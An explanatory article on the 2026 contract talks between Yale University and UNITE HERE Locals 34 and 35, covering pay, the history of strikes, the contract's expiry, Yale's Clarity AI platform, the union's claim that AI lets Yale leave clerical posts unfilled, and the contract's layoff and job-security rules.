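# The 2026 dispute between Yale and its unions over pay and AI

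## The rally, the unions and Yale's AI programme

The 2026 dispute between Yale University, in New Haven, Connecticut, and its unions is over pay, benefits and the university's use of artificial intelligence (AI) in office work. Yale is bargaining with two branches, or "locals", of the union UNITE HERE: Local 34, which represents clerical and technical workers, and Local 35, which represents service and maintenance workers. Their 2022 contract runs to 17 January 2027, and talks on its successor began in 2025. The unions want raises that make up for inflation. They also want AI guardrails, which are contract terms that limit an employer's use of AI or attach conditions to it. Yale says its staff use AI voluntarily.

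On 14 October 2026 thousands of workers and supporters marched in New Haven under the slogan "We Can't Keep Up" and called on Yale's president, Maurie McInnis, to settle. Deminne (2026) covered the march in *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* for People's World, a left-wing news site sympathetic to the unions, and gave the turnout only as "thousands". Locals 34 and 35 marched with Local 33, the union of Yale's graduate teachers and researchers. Local 217, another branch of UNITE HERE, joined them, as did New Haven Rising, a community group allied with the unions.

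The slogan began as a complaint about the cost of living, but by October speakers were also using it to talk about workload. A member of Local 34 told the crowd that she now does work that three people used to do, because Yale doesn't fill jobs when people leave. She said Yale's administration calls AI optional, but understaffing constantly pushes her towards Clarity, the university's own AI platform. A high school student said his mother, a member of Local 35, often has to stay late because her workplace is short of staff, and she still cannot make ends meet. Gwen Mills, the president of UNITE HERE, promised the backing of the union's 300,000 members in the United States and Canada. Barbara Vereen, Local 34's staff director, said the three Yale locals would not let the university divide them: "We want three contracts, because we're one union and they're one Yale."

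### The three locals

Deminne puts the three locals' combined membership at around 9,000. UNITE HERE Local 34 had 3,933 members, according to *Artificial University*, its 2026 report on AI at Yale. Its members include administrative assistants, clinical receptionists and research assistants, and nearly 80 percent are women. Local 35's members work in the dining halls, facilities and plant. Local 34's work is therefore the easiest for a chatbot to take over, and most of the argument about AI concerns its members.

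Local 33 is much newer to bargaining. Its members ratified their first contract by 1,705 votes to 10, with more than 3,200 eligible to vote, the Yale Daily News reported in *Local 33 ratifies first contract in landslide vote*. The contract raised the minimum stipend for doctoral workers to $48,330, and Local 33 told its members that it also secured Yale's recognition of the union until at least 2031. The 2022 agreement binds only Yale and Locals 34 and 35, so its expiry in January does not affect the graduate workers' contract. It is unclear what Vereen's call for three contracts will mean for them.

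### From the first strike to the 2021 settlement

Yale's clerical and technical staff formed Local 34 in 1983, when, in the words of UNITE HERE Local 34's *New to Yale?*, they "created a union in our own image". In the spring of 1984, Baughman reported in *The State of the Union*, a Harvard Crimson article, that 1,800 clerical and technical workers had threatened to "shut down" the campus, and that only a last-minute compromise within the union had averted a strike. Local 34 struck later that year and won its first contract, according to a People's World article on the strike's thirtieth anniversary. *Yale's Unions See Better Relations*, a later Crimson article by Shih, says the strike lasted ten weeks and places it in the 1983–84 academic year. The length is plausible, but the autumn of 1984 is a more likely date, since Baughman reported that a strike had been averted that spring.

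The Yale Alumni Magazine, in *Light & Verity*, counted seven strikes at Yale between 1969 and 2003. Mike Peel, then the university's lead labour negotiator, told the magazine that this history was "one of the worst in the American labor movement", and he blamed the strikes on workers' feeling that faculty and managers looked down on them. The strikes stopped after 2003. The contract that Locals 34 and 35 ratified in January 2017 was the third in a row without a strike, and by then most of Yale's workers had never seen one.

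Part of the change was procedural. In their 2009 settlement, the parties agreed to start talks on the next contracts at least twelve months before the old ones ran out. UNITE HERE said at the time that the hope was for "early and peaceful settlements". The 2022 agreement has a similar provision with an earlier start. Negotiations at Yale are therefore long partly because both sides have agreed to begin them early.

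In the last round of negotiations, Yale and the two unions took nearly fifteen months to reach a tentative deal in 2021, according to the Yale Daily News article *Yale and local Labor unions arrive at tentative contract agreement*. Members ratified it on 20 October, after sixteen months that The New Journal (2021), a Yale student magazine, called "acrimonious". The contracts covered more than 5,000 workers and created a hiring pipeline meant to give New Haven residents forty additional jobs a year, half of them full-time posts with union wages and benefits.

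That settlement fixed pay five years in advance. Rayala (2021) reported in the Yale Daily News that Local 34's members would get raises of 2.25 percent a year from 2022 to 2024 and 2.5 percent a year in 2025 and 2026, plus another 2 percent a year for people in their first eleven years at Yale. Local 35's president, Bob Proto, told the New Haven Independent that its raises came to 13 percent over the five years.

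The other is job security, which The New Journal described as unprecedented. One provision of the contract, Yale University and UNITE HERE Locals 34 and 35's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2022), covers registration, coding and billing staff at Yale's medical practice. While the contract lasts, Yale may not lay them off as a direct result of moving their work out of New Haven or subcontracting it. For some of these staff, the bar on layoffs through subcontracting no longer applies if the practice's income from privately insured and self-paying patients fails to grow. A limit on layoffs does not stop Yale from leaving a post empty after its holder resigns, which is the complaint Local 34 now makes about AI.

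### The talks since 2025

A one-paragraph section of the 2022 agreement, titled "Labor Peace Agreement", required a joint board of managers and union leaders to start negotiating the next contract by 14 July 2025, eighteen months before the 2022 agreement was due to expire.

The two sides date the start of the talks differently. Yale said in September 2025 that they had begun "this summer". *March & Rally for a Fair Contract at Yale* (2026), an April notice from the Connecticut AFL-CIO, the state's federation of unions, said the workers had been fighting for a contract for seven months, which points to a start in September 2025. By the unions' count, the talks were about thirteen months old at the October 2026 march, or fifteen if they began at the July deadline.

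The first large demonstration was on 25 September 2025. Marchers gathered at 5 p.m. on the New Haven Green, the city's central square, and walked down College Street to the School of Medicine, where some of the unions' members work. The Yale Daily News article *Thousands rally for higher pay in Yale unions' contract negotiations* put the crowd at about 2,000, as did the unions' spokesman, Ian Dunn. The Connecticut AFL-CIO's *Stand with Yale Workers* (2025) had advertised the event as the "We Can't Keep Up Rally", so the slogan is at least a year older than the march of October 2026.

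Prices dominated that first rally. Raven Turquoise-Moon, a senior administrative assistant with nineteen years at Yale, said that rents in New Haven had risen by hundreds of dollars and wages had not risen to match. Dunn named pay that keeps up with inflation as a top priority. The student paper's account of the speeches also lists job security and child care among the demands. It does not mention AI, although Local 34 had asked its members about AI in a survey that March, before bargaining began.

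That had begun to change by 23 April 2026, when the unions marched again from the Green. The Connecticut AFL-CIO's notice listed "critical job protection language that outlines how new technologies can affect our work" beside better pay and health care. On health care, the unions wanted much shorter waits for appointments. Waiting times are a bargaining matter because, under the 2022 agreement, new employees in both locals can, with rare exceptions, enrol only in Yale Health, the university's own health plan, for their first three full years. The agreement also sets the plan a target of 35 days for routine preventive appointments in internal medicine, measured by the average wait for the third-next open slot.

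The federation had invited people to join "thousands" at the April march. Afterwards the pro-union blog CT People Before Profits wrote of "hundreds" of union workers and allies in *Yale Workers Say "We Can't Keep Up"* (2026). Mills spoke at that march too and pledged the whole union's support. With one figure from a union spokesman and two loose descriptions from friendly outlets, it is unclear whether the movement grew between September 2025 and October 2026. AI did become a larger part of it. The October march came in the same week as coverage of Local 34's report on AI, and a speaker at the rally described Clarity by name.

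The dispute was still unresolved at the end of that month. On 29 October 2026, Glesby reported in *Yale labor unions push for AI protections*, written for the New Haven Independent and CT Mirror, that Yale's approach to AI had left the unions alarmed about "the future of human labor at the university".

Thirteen to fifteen months of talks is normal by the standard of 2021, but that year the unions ratified their contracts 95 days before the new terms took effect. At the march on 14 October 2026, also 95 days before the changeover, they were still demanding a deal.

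### What happens on 17 January 2027

The 2022 agreement runs until 12:01 a.m. on 17 January 2027 "and from year to year thereafter" unless someone terminates it. If neither Yale nor the unions act, its terms continue for another year, along with any provisions of the 2002, 2009, 2013 and 2017 contracts that the parties have not since changed. The 2017 contracts set out the termination procedure in a separate article for each local, so one local's contract could end while the other's continues.

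A rollover would keep the unions' existing protections alive, including the limits on layoffs that last only as long as the contract does. Financially, it would suit Yale better than the unions, because the last of the scheduled general raises took effect in January 2026. Newer staff in Local 34 would still receive their 2 percent steps, which the agreement extends to January 2031, and workers might get something from the contract's cost-of-living adjustment, a pay rise set by a formula tied to inflation. But health premiums for 2027 are already set, and an employee's weekly contribution for Yale Health will rise from $9 to $10 for single coverage and from $25 to $28 for a family.

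Whether the contract rolls over or is terminated could determine whether the unions can strike. American union contracts commonly include a promise not to strike while the contract is in force, and that promise ordinarily ends with the contract. The "labor peace" section of the 2022 agreement contains no such promise and deals only with good relations and the start of negotiations. But the agreement carries forward a lot of language from older contracts. If that language includes the usual no-strike clause, a rollover would extend the ban for a year and termination would lift it.

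The National Labor Relations Act, the federal law that governs unions at private employers, requires a party that wants to end or change a contract to give the other side at least sixty days' written notice. Workers may not strike during that time. For a contract that ends on 17 January, notice is due by 18 November 2026. Giving notice is a routine step in bargaining and does not by itself signal a strike. After a contract ends, the employer must generally keep most pay and conditions as they are while bargaining continues.

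Yale and its unions have gone a long time between contracts before. Their contract expired in January 2002 with no successor ready, and the last of the seven strikes counted by the alumni magazine came the following year. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Pair of Yale Unions Approve Contract* that the dispute ended with an eight-year contract backdated to January 2002. Local 34 approved it by 756 votes to 10 and Local 35 by 535 to 11. The workers waited well over a year for the contract, but it covered the intervening months. That precedent is more than twenty years old, and it shows only that the unions' options may widen on 17 January, not that a strike or a settlement has to follow.

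### Yale's AI programme

In August 2024 Yale committed $150 million over five years to AI. According to Deminne, the money pays for graphics processing units (the chips that run AI models), Clarity, faculty posts in AI and research support. Local 34's report is less precise about the timing and describes the $150 million as invested in 2024. The fund supports research as well as administration, and a university would spend money on chips and professorships even if it had no plans for its clerical staff, so the total is a poor guide to what Yale spends on automating offices.

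Clarity, released in late 2024, is the part of Yale's AI programme that reaches the unions' members. It is a wrapper, a layer of software between users and AI models that other companies have built, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Staff type requests into a page that Yale runs, and one of the models produces the answer shown there. Yale could therefore give all its office staff a chatbot without building its own model. Clarity can also improve whenever those companies improve their products, without any Yale office making a new decision about anyone's job.

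This design makes it hard to say what "introducing" the technology means. Clarity is a general tool whose effect on a job depends on how a manager or colleague uses it, whereas a new payroll system changes known tasks on a known date. The parties signed their agreement in January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had older kinds of office technology to go by. Local 34 argues that the rollout still breached the agreement's technology clause, which covers notice and bargaining when new technology changes members' jobs. The union has filed a grievance, a formal complaint that an employer has broken the contract.

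Training followed in 2025, as part of a campaign to encourage AI use across the campus. Yale held events called "Prompt-A-Thons", where, Deminne reports, IT staff learned to use AI to draft communications plans, prepare budget proposals and analyse feedback from faculty. These are general office tasks, so the same lessons would be useful in almost any department.

Some departments ran their own sessions. Dana Greene, a senior administrative assistant in the School of Public Health, told Local 34 that her manager required the whole department to attend an "AI Training" meeting on 29 October 2025, led by a university systems specialist. Staff worked through ways they might use AI in their jobs, such as writing emails, producing meeting notes and getting help with Excel. She said her manager then brought up AI at about every second team meeting and encouraged her to try Clarity first when she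 had questions about the university's travel rules. An anonymous worker in the Office of Development, which raises money from donors, described a group called the AI Community of Practice that was compiling a best-practice guide for the department.

The union chose which workers to quote, so their accounts cannot show how common such sessions were. Greene's account does show how Yale's description of AI as voluntary and the union's claims of pressure can both be partly true, because a university's general policy can make a tool optional while a manager makes the training compulsory and keeps asking about it.

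## The unions' position on AI and staffing

UNITE HERE Local 34's argument begins with pressure to use AI but is mainly about jobs. The union expects Yale to shrink its clerical workforce by leaving posts empty rather than by announcing mass layoffs. In *Artificial University*, it calls this "passive automation," in which an employer uses AI to do more of its office work and then does not need to replace people who quit or retire. The union says a "slow, steady attrition of middle-class clerical work" has already begun, and it expects the same to happen at companies and in governments.

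The union argues that managers press staff to use AI, which takes over some of the writing and looking-up that fills a clerical worker's day. It says that when someone leaves, Yale does not fill the job, so each remaining worker has more of the work that the software cannot do. Deminne reports that the union believes Yale does this because management wants to maximise revenue.

A job can disappear even if AI cannot do all of it. Suppose a chatbot saves each of ten administrative assistants four hours a week. The forty hours saved add up to about one full-time job, so a manager may decide not to fill the next vacancy. Local 34 similarly argues that AI will not replace jobs one for one.

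Attrition is also harder for a union to fight than layoffs. A layoff affects a known person on a known date, and union contracts usually set rules for it. When a post stays empty, nobody has lost a job, and only the colleagues who pick up the work have a complaint. Each vacancy may also have an ordinary explanation, such as a tight budget or a reorganisation. Local 34 therefore points to the fall in its total membership since the spring of 2025.

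The unions' allies have not always blamed AI for the cuts. In its notice for the April 2026 march, the Connecticut AFL-CIO wrote that Yale had reduced staff and non-tenure faculty while claiming to be in "dire straits". Financial trouble and AI could both contribute to the cuts, since a university that is short of money has a reason to leave posts empty and AI may make it easier to manage with fewer staff. Layoffs were still an issue in June, when CT People Before Profits (2026) wrote that grievances about layoffs and rising health costs were mounting, though the blog may have meant general complaints rather than formal grievances.

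### The March 2025 survey

UNITE HERE Local 34 surveyed its whole membership in March 2025 to prepare for bargaining and received 2,455 responses. Of the respondents, 719, or 29 percent, said AI or automation was in use in their departments.

The union had 4,112 members in April 2025, according to Deminne, so about 60 percent of them replied. That is a good response rate for a voluntary survey, but some 1,650 people did not answer. The true share of members with AI or automation in their departments could have been anywhere from 17 percent, if none of those people had it, to 58 percent, if all of them did. It was probably much closer to 29 percent than to either extreme, because the survey was about the next contract, and people with AI in their offices had no obvious reason to be much more or less likely than others to answer it.

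The wording of the question is a bigger problem, because "AI or automation" could mean a chatbot or scheduling or payroll software that Yale had used for years. Members answered for their departments, not themselves, so someone who had never opened Clarity could truthfully say yes because a colleague used it, and someone else could say no without knowing that a manager was drafting letters with it. The answers therefore cannot show how many members used AI, how often, whether anyone pressed them to, or whether Yale left any jobs unfilled because of it.

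The survey was also conducted early, when Clarity was only a few months old and seven months before the compulsory training session that Dana Greene described. The share has probably risen above 29 percent since then, but a single survey can't show by how much.

### Three accounts of changed work

Local 34 relies on its members' accounts of how AI affects particular jobs. The union says that AI's promoters consistently leave out the people whose jobs are changing, and it presents the report as a first step towards including them.

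Greene's manager suggested she use Clarity for questions about travel rules. Greene said she would once have asked the manager. UNITE HERE Local 34 says other managers have told staff to ask Clarity before coming to them. Greene did not describe a penalty for ignoring her manager's suggestion, but an assistant whose manager repeats it every few weeks may reasonably doubt that she is free to decline.

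After Clarity's release, the anonymous worker in the Office of Development was told to use it for as many duties as possible. By April 2025, the worker said, using AI was "a mandatory and non-negotiable part of my job". An email encouraged the worker to describe to colleagues how they had automated manual tasks. The group compiling the department's AI guide was particularly interested in how the worker used Clarity to edit the text in a spreadsheet before uploading it to another program, one of many such small tasks in clerical jobs.

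The same worker said the department now expects new hires to be "extremely fluent" in AI and quoted a recent advertisement for a Local 34 job. Yale wanted someone who "successfully engages with the university's AI platforms to enhance productivity" in data analysis and who would work with other units and vendors to maintain software, including "our AI models". The advertisement's wording is milder than the worker's summary, but it is probably the best evidence in the report that AI use is not wholly voluntary, because an applicant who would rather not use AI is a weaker candidate. The advertisement also complicates the union's case a little, because a department that had taken up AI was still hiring for at least one union job.

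The worker asked for anonymity out of fear of retaliation, so an outsider cannot question them. But emails and job advertisements leave records, and Yale could produce those records if the account is wrong.

Until the autumn of 2025, Tamera Sternberger, a programme coordinator in the same office, helped to draft, edit and revise large email appeals to donors at Yale College. A campaign usually took several weeks and many versions with her manager. She said her managers now produce nearly all of this text with AI and rarely ask her for any of it. Deminne quotes her as saying that writing and editing had been at least half of her job. She says the creative parts of her work have been "automated away", and she now spends her time on event logistics, moving equipment and setting up rooms.

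Sternberger used to write drafts for her manager to review, and now the manager gets them from a chatbot without involving her. Managers are outside the bargaining unit, the group of jobs that the union's contract covers, so Local 34 has lost this work even though people at Yale still do part of it. The border between clerical and managerial jobs was already contentious enough that the 2022 agreement had a separate section on it.

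Sternberger still has her job, so her account alone does not show that the workforce is shrinking. If she left, Yale would have to decide whether to hire another writer, hire someone to run events, or not replace her. Local 34 fears that Yale will increasingly choose not to replace workers in cases like hers.

The most direct account of unfilled jobs came from the Local 34 member who told the October rally that she was doing the work of three people. She said Yale left the jobs empty and the understaffing then drove her to use Clarity, whereas the union argues that AI is what makes it possible to leave posts empty. Both could be true, with vacancies pushing staff towards AI and their use of it making the next vacancy easier to leave open. But if Yale is leaving posts empty mainly for other reasons, contract limits on AI could take away a tool that overworked staff use to cope and leave them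 just as short of colleagues.

The three accounts in the report are also hard to generalise from, since two come from the Office of Development, where much of the work is writing to donors, and chatbots are good at producing polite, persuasive letters. According to Deminne, the groups most affected include administrative assistants, clinical receptionists and research assistants, which are some of the largest in the union. Greene is an administrative assistant, but none of the three accounts comes from a clinic or a laboratory, where a receptionist may spend the day with patients and a research assistant with samples.

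If Yale's position is that AI use is voluntary for everyone, one confirmed case of a manager making it compulsory would disprove it. But Local 34 claims that "many workers" feel consistent pressure to train on AI and use it, and it needs a count of those workers to support this. The survey did not provide one because its question was about whether a department uses AI, not about pressure.

Deminne's article adds detail to the union's account but does not independently confirm it. She is herself a UNITE HERE member in New Haven, according to her People's World author page, *Renee Deminne* (2026).

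### Errors and who answers for them

UNITE HERE Local 34 also says that AI has in some cases made clerical and technical work less efficient, and that its errors have sometimes lowered the quality of service to people at Yale. A handful of well-documented incidents would be enough to support these claims, and both could be true even if AI saves time in most offices.

Local 34's main worry is who will be blamed when AI misleads a worker. It gives the example of a clerical worker whose manager has told her to ask AI before booking travel, and who makes an expensive booking mistake because the AI was wrong. The union says Yale has not yet introduced any protection for workers who make errors because of wrong information from AI. The example is hypothetical, but it follows closely from what Greene described.

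Under the older arrangement, an assistant who acted on her manager's answer had some protection if it was wrong. When the manager sends her to Clarity instead, the manager has not seen the answer, and the assistant's name is on the booking. She can check Clarity's answer against the written travel policy, but then she has done the research anyway and the AI has saved her little. Local 34 believes the harm from a mistake could far outweigh the few minutes of conversation the manager saves.

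This complaint seems to conflict with the rest of the union's case, because if AI makes office work slower and worse, it is not obvious how Yale could use it to get by with fewer people. UNITE HERE's answer at the national level is that employers often adopt technology that is not very good. Carlos Aramayo, president of the union's Local 26, which represents hospitality workers in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, made this argument to a US Senate committee in *Written Statement of UNITE HERE* (2025). He used the economist Daron Acemoglu's term "so-so" technologies for tools that can just about do a job but do not raise productivity. His examples were self-checkout machines in stadiums, robotic bartenders and chatbots on hotel switchboards.

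The same reasoning applies to a university office, although it is a different kind of workplace. A manager decides whether to refill a post based on how much work AI is expected to save. If it saves less, the post is still empty and the remaining staff do the extra work. On this reading, passive automation can happen even if AI works poorly, as long as managers believe it works well enough and leave posts empty for that reason. The link between that belief and the empty posts is the part of the argument that the members' accounts document least.

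### Women and New Haven

Local 34 sees the loss of clerical jobs as an issue for women in particular, since they make up most of its membership. Office and administrative support is also the second-largest occupation for women in New Haven, according to Deminne. If other employers in the city follow Yale, as the union expects, this would affect many women who have never worked for the university.

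Officials elsewhere have raised the same concern. In August 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York met women workers while preparing proposals on job losses from AI (LaMantia, *State warns AI poses threat to office jobs mostly held by women*, 2026). Women hold 84 percent of administrative and clerical jobs in the state (News 12, *Gov. Hochul launches feedback sessions for workers impacted by AI*, 2026), so Local 34's membership is fairly typical of the occupation.

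These percentages show who would bear the losses if clerical work shrank, but not whether AI is shrinking it or whether women at Yale have so far fared worse than men. Answering those questions would require comparing changes in the number of clerical posts with changes in the numbers in Yale's other jobs.

The concern about New Haven arises because attrition spares current employees but reduces the number of new people Yale hires. Some of those new hires would have been local residents coming through the hiring pipeline in the 2021 settlement. Filling fewer vacancies would probably make the pipeline's yearly target harder to meet. A promise not to lay anyone off would not help residents who are still waiting to be hired.

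### The AI guardrails the unions want

The unions have publicly described their AI demands only in broad terms. The Connecticut AFL-CIO's April notice refers to "job protection language" and Glesby's October headline to "AI protections", but neither phrase is a contract term, and the unions do not appear to have published the text of their proposals to Yale.

The unions' exact demands are therefore unknown. They may want to bar certain uses of AI, or they may want a longer notice period and a stronger right to negotiate before Yale introduces a new tool. They may also have asked for a right to decline to use AI, protection from discipline when an AI's answer is wrong, or a commitment to refill posts when people leave. Any of these would address a complaint in *Artificial University*, but the complaints are not necessarily proposals. It is also unclear whether Local 35 wants the same terms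 for dining and maintenance workers, since the technology clause in the 2022 agreement covers only Local 34. Local 34 has already filed a grievance accusing Yale of breaking that clause, so it may want a version that is easier to enforce.

The national union's record suggests what UNITE HERE locals usually ask for. The union started a technology programme in 2018. Aramayo told the Senate committee that by October 2025, contracts covering more than two-thirds of its members required employers to negotiate over new technology and the changes it causes. The union had used this language to reach about a hundred agreements at hundreds of worksites, including some universities. In several cases, it won the language only by striking or threatening to strike. Aramayo said the union does not oppose new technology "out of hand" and wants its members to get training and a share of any new jobs it creates.

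He also said the union wants software that directs people's work to explain its suggestions and leave workers free to depart from them. Workers should have regular training and be able to see and correct the records employers keep of their work, which should be kept only as long as necessary. The main example was hotel housekeeping, where one program gave a housekeeper eleven rooms on two floors in an order that made her change floors four times and switch wings three more times, pushing a heavy cart. UNITE HERE has since settled agreements under which such programs may recommend an order but not impose one.

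These proposals are not the Yale locals' own and would need some adapting. Clarity does not assign anyone's tasks, so a rule that software may only advise would change little at Yale, where the pressure to use AI comes from managers. The nearest equivalent would be a right to ignore a manager's suggestion to use AI without penalty. Training would also need care, because UNITE HERE wants more of it nationally, while a compulsory training session is one of the complaints at Yale. The two positions are compatible if the Yale workers object to learning a tool they had no say in adopting, rather than to training itself.

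Nothing on Aramayo's list for software would require an employer to fill a vacancy. A hotel still needs someone to clean each room, even if software sets the order, but an office can run for years with one fewer assistant. To stop what Local 34 describes as passive automation, the Yale unions would need terms on staffing as well as software. It is not publicly known whether they have asked for any staffing terms.

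## Yale's position on AI and job security

Yale has told the unions that nobody has to use AI. Its strongest evidence on job security is the contract, which gives a long-serving clerk who loses her job three months' notice and then more than a year on full pay while she looks for another post at Yale.

### Voluntary use of AI

UNITE HERE Local 34 says Yale's position is that AI use "is not mandatory", which the union disputes. This is an opponent's paraphrase, and it leaves unclear whether staff can refuse when a manager insists. If they can, the Development worker who called AI use "mandatory and non-negotiable" had a right to refuse.

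Yale wants clerical workers to learn AI tools partly to raise productivity. In a job advertisement that Local 34 quotes, the university asked for someone who would use AI "to enhance productivity", which could mean that the same staff do more or that fewer staff do the same amount.

The 2022 agreement between Yale University and UNITE HERE Locals 34 and 35 includes the principle that training allows staff whose work is changing or disappearing to learn new skills and "continue providing value to the University". The parties also planned structured training for "jobs of the future", and Yale agreed to train staff who use a major new system.

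Compulsory AI training is therefore not in itself a sign of bad faith. The union would probably have had a stronger complaint if Yale had released Clarity without training anyone. Dana Greene said her manager kept bringing up AI in team meetings after her session, and the duty to train is a weaker defence of that.

Neither the advertisement nor the agreement includes a promise about what Yale will do with the time that AI saves. The claim that AI is optional does not address this either, because Yale could let workers ignore Clarity and still not replace colleagues who leave.

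### Yale's freedom to reorganise work

In its 2022 agreement with Yale, Local 34 accepted much of the university's case for being free to reorganise work. The agreement describes "flexibility, speed, and efficiency" in changing people's assignments as an interest both sides share, as long as Yale is fair to the staff concerned. Local 34 also committed to "adapting quickly to changing operational needs", and the agreement states that this commitment is not limited to layoffs.

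A separate section covers departmental changes to assignments or reporting lines. Yale notifies Local 34, and the two sides may then spend 21 days sharing facts and looking for a solution. If they don't find one, or if Local 34 chooses not to take part, both sides retain their existing contractual rights. A department can therefore make the change after three weeks unless another part of the contract forbids it. Under the technology clause, Yale also makes the final decision on a new tool.

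In exchange, Local 34 got better protection for people whose jobs disappear. The union welcomed this at the time, announcing "historic new job security protections" on Facebook, the Yale Daily News reported. In a joint press release on the deal, Yale's spokesperson, Karen Peart, and three union representatives said the two sides had worked together to preserve union staff's jobs, according to the New Haven Independent's *Yale, Unions Reach Tentative 5‑Year Pact*.

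Yale can also cite its conduct during the pandemic. In a May 2021 statement, quoted in full in the New Haven Independent's *March Presses Yale On Contract Talks*, Peart said Yale had laid off nobody "as a direct result" of its response to Covid-19. She said it had kept hospitality staff on full pay when they had too little to do, and had moved them into cleaning or work as greeters at testing and vaccination sites. She also said the university's partnership with the unions had added more than 500 union jobs since 2003.

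This is Yale's account, and the word "direct" means it does not rule out other layoffs. The Yale Daily News' *Defining Essential* described one employee, Packtor, who lost her full-time position during the pandemic and was about to start temporary work after her maternity leave. But the pandemic gave Yale an obvious opportunity to lay off idle staff, and according to Peart, Yale found them other work instead.

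### A layoff from notice to pool

The layoff rules work in stages. If a clerk with eight years' service in the Office of Development received notice of layoff on 1 June 2026, her job would end on 30 August, because the 2022 agreement provides for 90 days' notice.

The first 30 days, to 1 July, are for examining the facts. The clerk, her manager and a union steward go through a checklist and write down the answers. The first questions cover money and reorganisation, such as whether a grant has ended or Yale has closed her unit. The next question is "Has technology replaced a need for the Staff Member?" A later one is whether technology is a factor in any change to the nature of her work and, if so, how.

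Other questions cover who decided to eliminate the job, when they decided, and whether all of its work will end. If some of the work remains, the manager should say who will do it and whether that person is outside the bargaining unit. These questions would be relevant if Yale ever laid off Tamera Sternberger, who says her managers now use AI to produce the letters she used to draft.

The written answers could give Local 34 a record of layoffs that involve AI, but they do not give it a veto. The process moves on to finding the clerk another job whether or not the two sides agree that the facts support a layoff. The union can keep proposing alternatives for the rest of the notice period and can use any rights it has elsewhere in the contract.

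A second checklist covers ways to avoid the layoff. One question is whether training in a technology would let the clerk stay or move to a different job, so learning to use Clarity could in principle keep someone employed at Yale.

Yale first looks for another job for the clerk within her "organizational unit". Yale has only five of these units, all very large. Development shares one with athletics, facilities, finance, human resources and information technology, among others. Yale may offer her a similar post at the same grade or the next grade down. She gets an interview for any such post she is qualified for, and managers may waive the usual skill and experience requirements. If her unit has nothing suitable, Yale looks in the other four on the same terms, including the one that covers the School of Medicine and Yale Health.

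The clerk may do temporary work during these weeks if her department can spare her. To prepare for the last stage, she must meet representatives of Yale and the union, write a CV and complete a skills assessment by 31 July, a month before her job ends.

If no transfer comes through, she enters the Interim Employment Pool on 30 August. People in the pool keep full pay and benefits while doing temporary jobs around the university. She must be available from 8:30 to 5:00, accept temporary work and training that match her qualifications, and keep applying for permanent jobs. Yale may discipline her if she does not. If her old job reopens, she may be able to return to it. Yale keeps its right to hire the most qualified candidate for each vacancy, so the pool does not guarantee her a permanent job.

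### How long the pool lasts

In her 2021 statement, Peart said that Local 34 staff with more than six years' service get "a minimum of 18 months of job security with full pay and benefits". She probably added three months' notice to fifteen months in the pool. Locals 34 and 35 gave the fifteen-month figure, up from twelve, for people with six or more years' service in a summary of their contract for 2002 to 2009. On those terms, the clerk in the example would stay on the payroll until 30 November 2027.

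Other figures have been reported for how long laid-off staff can stay in the pool. Yale's Mike Peel told the Yale Daily News in 2016 that clerical and technical staff had 22 months. An older Yale Daily News article, which dates the pool to 1992, gave the usual range as one to fifteen months, depending on service. Peel may have been counting an extension, since the 2022 agreement refers to older rules that let some people stay longer. Peart also told the Yale Daily News during the pandemic that laid-off staff had 18 months of priority in hiring, a separate benefit that does not itself include pay.

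The 2022 agreement keeps every part of the older job security article that it does not modify. It does not restate the basic pool period for long-serving staff, but none of its changes shortens it, so Peart's minimum of 18 months should still apply to them.

Newer staff gained the most in 2022. Staff with less than a year's service can now get one extra two-month period in the pool. Those with between one and five years can get two extra three-month periods, but they qualify for the second only if they have kept applying for jobs and accepting temporary work and training.

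The agreement also lets laid-off workers aged 50 to 54 with at least fifteen years' service stay in the pool until 55 if they can retire at that age. The 2002 contract had a similar rule but required twenty years of service by age 55.

Peel argued in 2016 that a layoff had "no economic impact" on clerical and technical staff. He said that most people in the pool eventually found other jobs at Yale, and that those who took a lower-rated job kept their old rate of pay. Local 34's Kennington replied that the pool existed only because the union had pressed for it for years. Both statements can be true, and Yale is entitled to cite a benefit it pays for, even if the union asked for it first.

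During an earlier budget squeeze, Ken Suzuki of Local 34 told the Yale Alumni Magazine that about 70 percent of the clerical and technical staff laid off in the previous year had worked in temporary posts while they applied for longer-term ones. Yale expected about 63 percent for a later group. Even if all of them got permanent jobs, roughly a third of the laid-off staff did not return by that route. For someone who leaves the pool without a job, the economic impact is delayed by more than a year but not avoided.

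### Posts that Yale leaves empty

All of these rules apply only after a notice of layoff, which is the unions' reply to Yale's case on job security. If the clerk in the example had resigned on 1 June and Yale had left her job unfilled, nobody would have gone through the checklist, and Yale would not have had to say whether technology had replaced her.

The rules may make attrition more attractive to managers. Before the 2022 raises, the middle of Local 34's five pay grades started at $24.62 an hour. At that rate, 18 months of full-time pay comes to about $72,000 before benefits. Yale gets some temporary work in return, but a department that waits for someone to leave avoids the expense. In the earlier budget squeeze, Yale laid off 447 people, 175 left voluntarily, and the rest of the cuts came from leaving vacancies unfilled, according to the Yale Alumni Magazine.

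Under the 2022 agreement, Local 34 can raise the issue in a joint committee for the central campus, which is supposed to discuss union jobs that Yale eliminates, moves outside the bargaining unit or leaves vacant and does "not replace". If the committee cannot settle a case, either side can take it to a higher board of managers and union leaders, which may respond or refer it to another committee. The union keeps any right it has to file a grievance, but none of these provisions obliges Yale to fill the post.

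Local 35 has stronger protection. The Yale Daily News' *After months of negotiations, Yale's unions ratify five-year contracts* (2021) reported that the union's contract bars layoffs while it lasts and requires Yale to hire someone for each employee who retires or otherwise leaves. Such a rule addresses what Local 34 calls passive automation, and Yale has already accepted one for its other large union.

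By January 2022, however, Yale and Local 35 were in dispute over what one-for-one replacement meant in the facilities department, including whether a replacement had to be in the same type of job. Local 35 agreed to suspend its grievances over job classification for 18 months, and the two sides were to reopen the language on 1 April 2023. The problem would probably be worse for clerical jobs, because AI can change what an assistant does without changing her title. Yale could also replace a writer with an events organiser and say it had filled the vacancy.

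### What lapses on 16 January 2027

Much of what Local 34 won on layoffs in 2022 is temporary. The part of the 2022 agreement that sets out the placement process expires on 16 January 2027, when the older job security rules return. The main contract can roll over for another year, but that would probably not extend this part, which has its own end date.

Staff would lose the 30-day review of the facts, both stages of the search for a transfer, the extra pool time for newer staff and the $50,000 a year for retraining. They would also lose a temporary guarantee that people whose hours Yale cuts to part-time keep their full pay for up to six months if they accept extra work from the pool. One of the retirement options for laid-off staff ends on the same day. Some safeguards on contracting out library and IT work end slightly earlier, on 31 December 2026.

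Yale would also lose Local 34's promise to adapt quickly to changing needs, which is in the same part of the agreement, so both sides have a reason to renew that part.

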